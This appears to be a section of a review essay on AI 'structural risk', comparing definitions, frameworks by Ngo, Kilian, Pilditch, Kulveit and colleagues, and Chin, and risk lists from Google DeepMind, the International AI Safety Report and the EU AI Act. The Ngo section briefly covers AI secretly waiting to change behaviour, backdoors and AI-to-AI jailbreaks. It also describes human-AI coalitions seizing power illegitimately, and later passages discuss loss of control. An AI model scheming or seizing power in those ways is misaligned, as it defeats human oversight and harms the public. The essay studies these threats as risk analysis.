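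| A risk is structural if | Uber crash | Published language model | Nuclear first strike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| changing one agent would hardly reduce it | No for this crash, perhaps for similar ones | Yes, if others would publish a similar model | No on the day, perhaps over a decade |
| incentives help to cause it | Yes, if the press reports are right | Yes | Yes |
| incentives are the main cause | Unclear | Unclear | Probably |
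| it involves neither accident nor misuse | No | No | Yes |
| harm arises from an accumulation of events | Probably not | Yes, if trust erodes gradually | Partly |

The definitions come closest to agreeing on the nuclear case, which helps explain why people use it so often. They disagree badly about the Uber crash, so a researcher counting structural failures of AI might include it or leave it out depending only on the definition used.

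Zwetsloot and Dafoe must have meant more by structural risk than "neither accident nor misuse", because that definition excludes the Uber crash, their main example of how structure affects AI. It is still the easiest definition to explain, and Clarke and Whittlestone introduced the idea in nearly those words.

The presence of incentives rules out very little, because some incentive can be found behind almost any accident. Suppose a hobbyist builds a cleaning robot for his own flat, forgets to tell it about a vase, and comes home to find the vase broken. Nobody was pressing him to hurry, but he wanted to finish before dinner, and an analyst could stretch the word "incentive" to cover that.

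Changing one agent is a better test, and it clearly excludes the hobbyist, since a more careful hobbyist would still have his vase. But in harder cases, an analyst can get a definite answer only by specifying the harm (this crash, or any crash like it), the period, and who would replace the agent. For example, the analyst could ask how much the chance of such a harm would fall over the next ten years if a typical competent person took over any one participant's job. The answer is a matter of degree, as it was for the skiers, and people may not know it.

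The answer to such a question can also count against a structural explanation. If Copeland was right about Germany's aims in 1914, for example, the railways mattered less than the Lawfare article suggested. So a claim that structure caused a particular harm can be wrong, even though the perspective in general can't be.

The older categories aren't much tidier. Anca Dragan, in the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, divided threats into misuse, systemic risks, accidents and misalignment. Her accidents are cases in which people let an AI make important decisions and it causes harm by mistake. Misalignment is separate, though Bensinger would call a misaligned AI that kills everyone an accident too. (Dragan added that she found systemic risks "really hard".)

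Rough categories may still point people towards remedies. One participant in Krueger's discussion compared AI with guns. Better safety procedures can prevent someone on a film set from mistaking a real gun for a prop, laws and security can prevent school shootings, and better international relations can prevent wars. Krueger replied that AI is very unlike guns, and accepted the categories only "in some very limited contexts". The comparison shows why people keep the categories, but the remedies often overlap. The Uber crash, for example, gave investigators reasons to recommend changes to the software, the company and the law.

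*TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, asks whose actions lead to the risk, whether those people are united, and whether they act deliberately. None of these basic questions uses the word "structural". The Uber crash involves one company that didn't mean to hurt anyone. The published model involves researchers and propagandists who aren't working together, and only the propagandists intend the harm. In the nuclear case, two rival governments frighten each other, and one strikes on purpose. The answers distinguish all three cases without anyone having to decide which cause was the main one, but they don't explain why people acted as they did.

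### Ngo's misaligned coalitions

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he did at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) proposed dropping a different distinction, the one between misuse (humans use AI to do bad things) and misalignment (AI decides to do bad things on its own). He argued that as AI systems become able to act for themselves, people will misuse them mainly by telling them to do something harmful, and that from then on the process looks much the same as if the AI had chosen the goal itself.

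The technical defences overlap as well. A company that monitors its AI for bad behaviour needs much of the same equipment to monitor its users. Finding out whether an AI is secretly waiting to change its behaviour is similar to finding a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in it. A message from one AI that makes another do harm would resemble a jailbreak, in which the message comes from a human user.

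Ngo thought the identity of the actors matters more for governments. If terrorists are the most likely to make biological weapons, it may be wise to keep powerful AI models from the public. If the danger comes from states, they will have the models anyway, and public access might help everyone else prepare a defence. A misaligned AI on a single server in the Bahamas is also a very different problem from one that runs throughout a major military.

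Ngo therefore suggested looking for a "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs that tries to take power illegitimately. It could range from a terrorist group to a much larger organisation, and for most purposes it wouldn't matter whether humans or AIs were in charge. He hoped this framing would also keep people who fear small groups and people who fear large ones from splitting into political camps.

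His argument is strongest for detection. Once a company has found the harmful activity, though, it needs to know who started it. Closing the account may be enough if a customer gave the order, but if the AI would do the same for any customer, the company has to retrain or withdraw it.

Ngo's proposal also remains agent-centric, because it replaces the person or machine at fault with a group at fault. Such a group could be behind a propaganda campaign, but Uber's engineers weren't trying to seize power, and neither is a government that fires its missiles for fear of losing them.

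## Structural risk in research frameworks and official risk lists

A way of looking at risk can be useful without clear boundaries, but researchers who want to measure structural causes, and institutions that have to assign work on them, need something more definite. Since 2022, several authors have tried to provide it, mostly by describing chains of cause and effect in more detail.

### Kilian's framework

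Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, sorted structural risks by what comes first in the chain. The version revised in 2025 has three categories:

- Antecedent structural causes: existing pressures or habits lead people to build, release or use AI dangerously.
- Antecedent AI system causes: an AI system changes the conditions in which people act, and harm follows from that.
- Harmful feedback loops: the pressures and the technology keep strengthening each other.

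The first two are close to Clarke's earlier division between AI risks with structural causes and other risks that AI makes worse, as Kilian acknowledges, but the loops are Kilian's addition.

A technological race can pass through all three. A company that fears a rival will beat it to market might release a model with strong hacking abilities before testing it properly, which is a structural cause. The model could make computer networks easier to attack than to defend, giving governments more reason to fear each other, which is an AI system cause. If the governments respond by putting more public money into AI and pressing companies to deliver sooner, they increase the pressure that led to the first hasty release, completing the loop.

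Kilian's real-world example is the rivalry between the United States and China. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian research and the armed forces, increased Western distrust. The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips, which, according to Kilian, created a black market in chips and sped up China's efforts to make its own. Each government could describe its latest step as a response to the other's.

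The categories don't separate risks very well. Kilian admits that deciding what came first is something of a chicken-and-egg problem. Kilian also writes that all structural risks involve feedback loops, so the third label can't distinguish one structural risk from another. That label is more useful as a reminder to ask whether a process reinforces itself, and how strongly.

The strength of a feedback loop can matter more than its existence, but a diagram that uses only arrows doesn't show it. In a simple model (not Kilian's), two countries each spend €50 billion a year on military AI, plus a fraction r of what the other spent the year before. If r is 0.5, each country's spending levels off at €100 billion a year. If r is 0.8, it levels off at €250 billion, and if r is 1 or more, it grows without limit.

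To get from arrows to numbers, Kilian proposes a structural risk index, similar to the indices that governments and companies use to judge political stability. It has four parts:

- diffusion, or how fast AI capabilities advance and how widely the systems spread;
- integration, or how quickly businesses and armed forces adopt them;
- policy, or whether governments and companies carry out safeguards or abandon them;
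- dependence, or how far people and organisations rely on AI.

An analyst would convert the measures to a common scale, such as 1 to 10, and combine them into a score for a country, an organisation or the world. Kilian says the index would track the forces behind the risks rather than the probability of any particular harm.

A single score could hide a lot. Say that higher numbers are more worrying, and one country scores 9 for diffusion, 9 for integration, 2 for policy and 4 for dependence. Another scores 4, 3, 9 and 8. Both total 24, but the first country has adopted AI quickly with strong safeguards, while the second has adopted it slowly with weak ones and already relies on it heavily. The index also lacks a direct measure of trust, although Kilian considers trust one of the three main drivers of structural risk, together with power and incentives. (Kilian does suggest adding a measure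 of trust between allies.)

Kilian presents the index as a design, with suggested data sources. A fair test would be to score countries for past years and see whether high scores came before hasty releases, serious incidents or international crises.

The scores could also supply starting values for agent-based models, computer simulations in which many actors, such as companies and governments, each follow simple rules. In the spending example, the rule is the formula containing r. A researcher could run the simulation thousands of times with different values to see which policies prevent escalation, then let officials try out decisions in a wargame. Kilian warns that a model with too many actors loses its usefulness. A simulation also shows only what follows from its rules, so researchers would still have to check whether real governments behave that way.

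### The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap

Pilditch, who like Kilian worked at the Transformative Futures Institute, examined one structural risk in much more detail in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024). The risk arises when organisations ask language models to help with forecasts and plans for problems that have no clear right answer.

Pilditch started from the premises that people are poor at reasoning about an uncertain future, that organisations increasingly want AI to help them do it, and that there was little evidence that language models did it well. Pilditch calls the resulting mistakes "misuse", even though they come from well-meaning users who rely on a tool more than its accuracy justifies.

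The running example is Organisation A, a government body that forecasts international politics. Seven things go wrong there:

1. The analysts can't easily tell whether a forecast was bad, because so many other things have changed in the meantime.
2. As nothing corrects them, they come to trust the model.
3. The organisation cuts back on human forecasting and loses people who could have noticed errors.
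4. Newer models write more convincing forecasts, which may be no more accurate.
5. Other organisations adopt the same tools, partly because they are afraid of being left behind.
6. Many organisations now get similar advice. Two neighbouring countries may both learn from a model that they should acquire the same piece of land.
7. Mistakes in one field do damage in others. If a country isolates itself because it wrongly expects a pandemic, it may run out of a food that it used to import. The future becomes even harder to forecast, which makes the first problem worse.

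This fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test of changing one agent fairly well. An analyst who refuses to use the model will be slower and more expensive than those who use it, and could not easily show that the extra work produced better forecasts.

Pilditch argues that the total harm is the product of how many decisions rely on AI, how often its advice is wrong, and how much harm each mistake does. If all three rise by half, the total becomes about 3.4 times as large.

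The sixth step can make a large failure more likely even when it improves the advice agencies receive. Suppose that ten agencies face the same kind of decision and each has an independent 10% chance of getting it wrong. On average one fails, and the chance that at least five fail together is only about 0.16%. If they all switch to one AI adviser that is wrong just 5% of the time, the average number of failures falls by half, but there is a 5% chance that all ten fail at once. The effect would be weaker in practice, because agencies would ask different questions and sometimes ignore the answers. Pilditch also accepts that tailoring the tools reduces it.

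The premise about accuracy is most likely to be out of date, since language models have improved a great deal since early 2024. Pilditch allowed for this. A tool only needs to be better than the people it replaces to do good, and more computing power should help it consider more possibilities, although it can't supply facts that nobody has.

The trap concerns questions that give users no feedback, so comparing people and models on questions whose answers later become known doesn't test for it directly. Pilditch suggests also checking forecasts for coherence, though coherent forecasts can still be badly wrong. A model that gives a war a 30% chance of starting within one year and a 20% chance within two has made a mistake, whether or not the war starts.

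Other parts of the trap would be easier to check. Researchers could see whether organisations that adopt these tools cut their forecasting staff, and whether the plans of different organisations become more alike. If neither happened, much of the loop would be missing, even if the models were inaccurate. Pilditch's conceptual argument uses complex systems theory to explain how the steps could reinforce each other, but it does not estimate how strongly they do.

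Pilditch recommends making users and developers aware of the problem, investigating how well the tools perform, and then improving the tools and the incentives around them. The same loops could spread good habits. If a few organisations demanded evidence of accuracy, developers would have a reason to provide it, and other organisations might do the same for fear of falling behind.

### Gradual disempowerment

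*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the most specific structural argument of these years. It starts with two reasons why governments and businesses serve people. People deliberately steer these institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The institutions also need people's work, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always applied.

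In a made-up example, a government spends €10 billion on schools, and the better-educated workers later pay €15 billion more in tax. Even a government that cared only about revenue would fund the schools. If AI takes over most of the work, the extra tax might fall to €3 billion, and the government would lose €7 billion on the schools. Citizens could still vote for schools, but their government would no longer gain by providing them.

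Kulveit and colleagues expect the deliberate methods to weaken too. A strike has little force if the company can replace the strikers with software. Like Dafoe, they worry that automated forces won't refuse orders as police officers and soldiers sometimes do. In culture, ideas that ruined the communities holding them have tended to disappear along with those communities. If AI systems come to produce and spread ideas largely among themselves, such ideas may no longer die out this way.

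"Gradual Disempowerment", by Kulveit and colleagues, describes a loss of human influence that nobody has to plan. Companies adopt AI because it is cheaper, governments adopt it because other governments do, and anyone who holds back is at a disadvantage. Each AI system might also do exactly what its user asked, so the paper isolates the effect of competition better than Critch did in the Production Web.

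They also explain why one institution may fail to protect people from another. Suppose AI companies make most workers redundant, and the state taxes the companies to pay everyone an income. People can still buy food, but the problem has moved from the economy to politics. They now rely for their income on a state that no longer needs them, and the companies can use their profits to lobby for lower taxes.

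People might not notice for some time that their share of the economy is shrinking. If their spending is 70 in an economy of 100, and it grows to 140 while the economy grows to 1,000, they are twice as rich but their share has fallen from 70% to 14%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The worse case is absolute disempowerment, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities.

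If people own all of the other 860, they still seem to be in charge. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership would be enough to keep them there, because owners who insist on making their own decisions would lose to owners who let faster AI systems decide. They cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite its early advantage. The comparison is suggestive, but the aristocrats lost power to other people, so it doesn't show that people as a whole can lose it.

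The best historical evidence comes from "rentier states", which rely largely on income from oil or other resources. Their governments need less from taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. Conversely, Kulveit and colleagues credit the need for educated workers with helping to bring democracy to South Korea and Taiwan. Norway fits the theory less well, because it is still a democracy despite its government's large oil income. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast the dependence that helped to create them, provided people build them first.

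This argument gives researchers things to measure, unlike the looser idea that incentives matter. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking workers' share of income alongside a new measure, AI's share of output. They would also track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much popular culture people still produce, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. They report no results for these new measures.

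A fall in workers' share of income would support only the first half of the argument. The second half, that institutions will then serve people less well, is harder to test because other things also make governments unresponsive. Wages may also be a poor warning sign. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so early wage growth would be consistent with both the theory and its opposite.

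Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that all the feedback in this story makes disempowerment worse, and society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". In real history, people organise, strike and vote, and they respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. The belief that AI will take everyone's jobs could produce a political movement long before that happens.

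The objection is a little unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the danger and work together to stop it. But their answer is mostly a list of reasons why resistance might fail. Whether it succeeds depends largely on timing. A general strike could force a government to act while employers still need workers, but might achieve nothing twenty years later. If people become alarmed early, events could go as Jedlička expects, even if Kulveit and colleagues are right about what would have happened without that early alarm.

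Jedlička also draws on the historian Alex Roland's view that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Dafoe used nearly the same image to argue that competition forces people through. Both views can be partly true. In the spending model, voters who oppose larger military budgets would lower r, but whether they lower it enough depends on the country.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions, taxing income from AI, and improving democratic institutions. They expect limits on AI to serve mainly as stopgaps. The more a limit costs, the more reason companies have to get around it, and a country that adopts one alone may lose influence to countries that don't. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

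### Pathways from cause to harm

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, diagrammed the steps leading to six risks. Such diagrams can at least show where someone might intervene. In one, based on Kulveit and colleagues' account of the economy, capable AI spreads through the economy and displaces workers, who then can't afford what they need to survive.

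Chin points out that it is hard to intervene at the start of this pathway because people want capable AI. Most of the work has to come later, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's basic needs are met. Meeting those needs would prevent hunger, but it wouldn't address the worry that people would become dependent on the state.

Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions:

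- whether anyone intends the harm;
- whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful;
- whether people, AI systems or both cause the harm;
- whether one agent or several are involved;
- whether causes lead to effects in a straight line or through loops and cascades;
- whether the harm spreads to outsiders;
- whether it comes directly from AI or from people's reaction to AI's effects.

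These questions break the vague word "structural" into parts that analysts can discuss separately. Chin classes both gradual loss of control and geopolitical conflict as unintended and non-linear. Only the conflict is a second-order harm, because a war caused by an AI race comes from the tension the race creates rather than from anything an AI system does.

The answers are open to dispute, as Chin acknowledges. For example, Chin classes harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as "internalized", meaning it falls mainly on those directly involved, even though most victims of an engineered pandemic would be bystanders.

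Chin assigned no probabilities to the steps, so the diagrams can't show which intervention would help most. Chin writes that almost any event could set off the conflict in the geopolitical pathway. Much as in the avalanche comparison, the diagram may therefore identify a dangerous situation without predicting when or how it will end badly.

### Three lists of risks

Institutions have to decide which risks to work on and who should work on them. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper divides severe risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misalignment here means that an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions, and a mistake means that it does harm without realising it. Shah and colleagues write that the four areas are "not a categorization", since they overlap and leave some risks out.

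Shah and colleagues grouped risks that call for similar remedies. For example, limiting access helps against many kinds of misuse, and ordinary safety engineering helps against many kinds of mistakes. Structural risks fit this grouping badly because, they say, each often needs its own approach, so for a developer the label mainly means that the usual tools won't be enough.

Shah and colleagues accepted much of the structural account of AI risk but left most of the work on it to others. Their plan excluded structural risks and mistakes, and concentrated on misuse and misalignment. They argued, however, that some of their technical work would help with structural risks indirectly. If developers learn to align models with any target, regulators can set general requirements, such as that a model must not mislead consumers, without listing every forbidden sentence. They also hoped for common standards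 that would prevent a race to the bottom on safety.

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The chapter on systemic risks covers the labour market and human autonomy. The report has no separate risk heading for nuclear deterrence, the clearest example of structural risk in the Lawfare article.

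Several people who developed structural ideas took part in this report. Two of its writers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also written "Gradual Disempowerment", and Dafoe, Whittlestone and Maas were among the reviewers. The choice of topics also reflects the report's narrower scope. Bengio and colleagues limited it to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered. Those problems remained, and the new edition was meant to complement other assessments, including a United Nations panel's.

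The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in another sense. It means a risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose AI models and is large enough to affect the European market or society as a whole. The definition depends on how far the harm could spread, whether or not incentives contribute to it. Chin reports that the EU's Code of Practice for these models lists four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

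| | What it includes | Who should act | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shah and colleagues, for Google DeepMind | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | Developers on the first three; mostly others on structural risks | Testing, training, monitoring and limits on access; new norms or institutions for structural risks |
| Bengio and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report* | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks (labour market and human autonomy) | Policymakers, who can use the evidence to decide | No specific policy recommendations |
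| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, with regulators supervising them | Legal duties to assess and reduce the risks and to report serious incidents |

The same harm can therefore have different names on different lists. If a terrorist uses a model to make a pathogen, Google DeepMind classifies this as misuse, the *International AI Safety Report* as malicious use, and the EU as a systemic risk. If thousands of firms adopt ordinary AI tools and put many people out of work, the *International AI Safety Report* classifies the harm as systemic, but it isn't among the EU Code's four systemic risks. If a company rushes out a model for fear of a rival and then loses control of it, all three lists include the loss of control in some form,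 but the competitive pressure that contributed to it is easy to miss.

### From a list to a change in incentives

None of these lists is good evidence that naming structural risks leads to action on incentives. Google DeepMind named them and set them aside in the same paper, which was reasonable for a technical plan. Bengio and colleagues deliberately recommend no particular policies. Any measure would have to come from governments that read their report, and it would be hard to show that the report prompted it. They observe that most efforts to manage AI risks are still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices by law.

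The EU's list probably does the most to change incentives, even though none of its four risks is structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense. The Act's legal duties apply to every company that offers a covered model in the EU, so no company falls behind its competitors by being careful. The duties would have the same effect if the Act called the risks something else.

The Act leaves other incentives alone, so companies can still gain a great deal by finishing first. It also exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it can do little about a government's fear that its missiles are vulnerable. The September 2026 proposals to pace AI development addressed competition more directly, but they followed a summer of security incidents, which seem a likelier cause than the inclusion of structural risk in any risk list.

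Adding competition to the EU's list might not achieve much by itself. A company could test its own model thoroughly and still not learn whether its rivals were reducing their testing. It would be more useful to require companies to tell a regulator their planned release dates and any cuts in testing time, so that the regulator could see when several of them were starting to rush at once.
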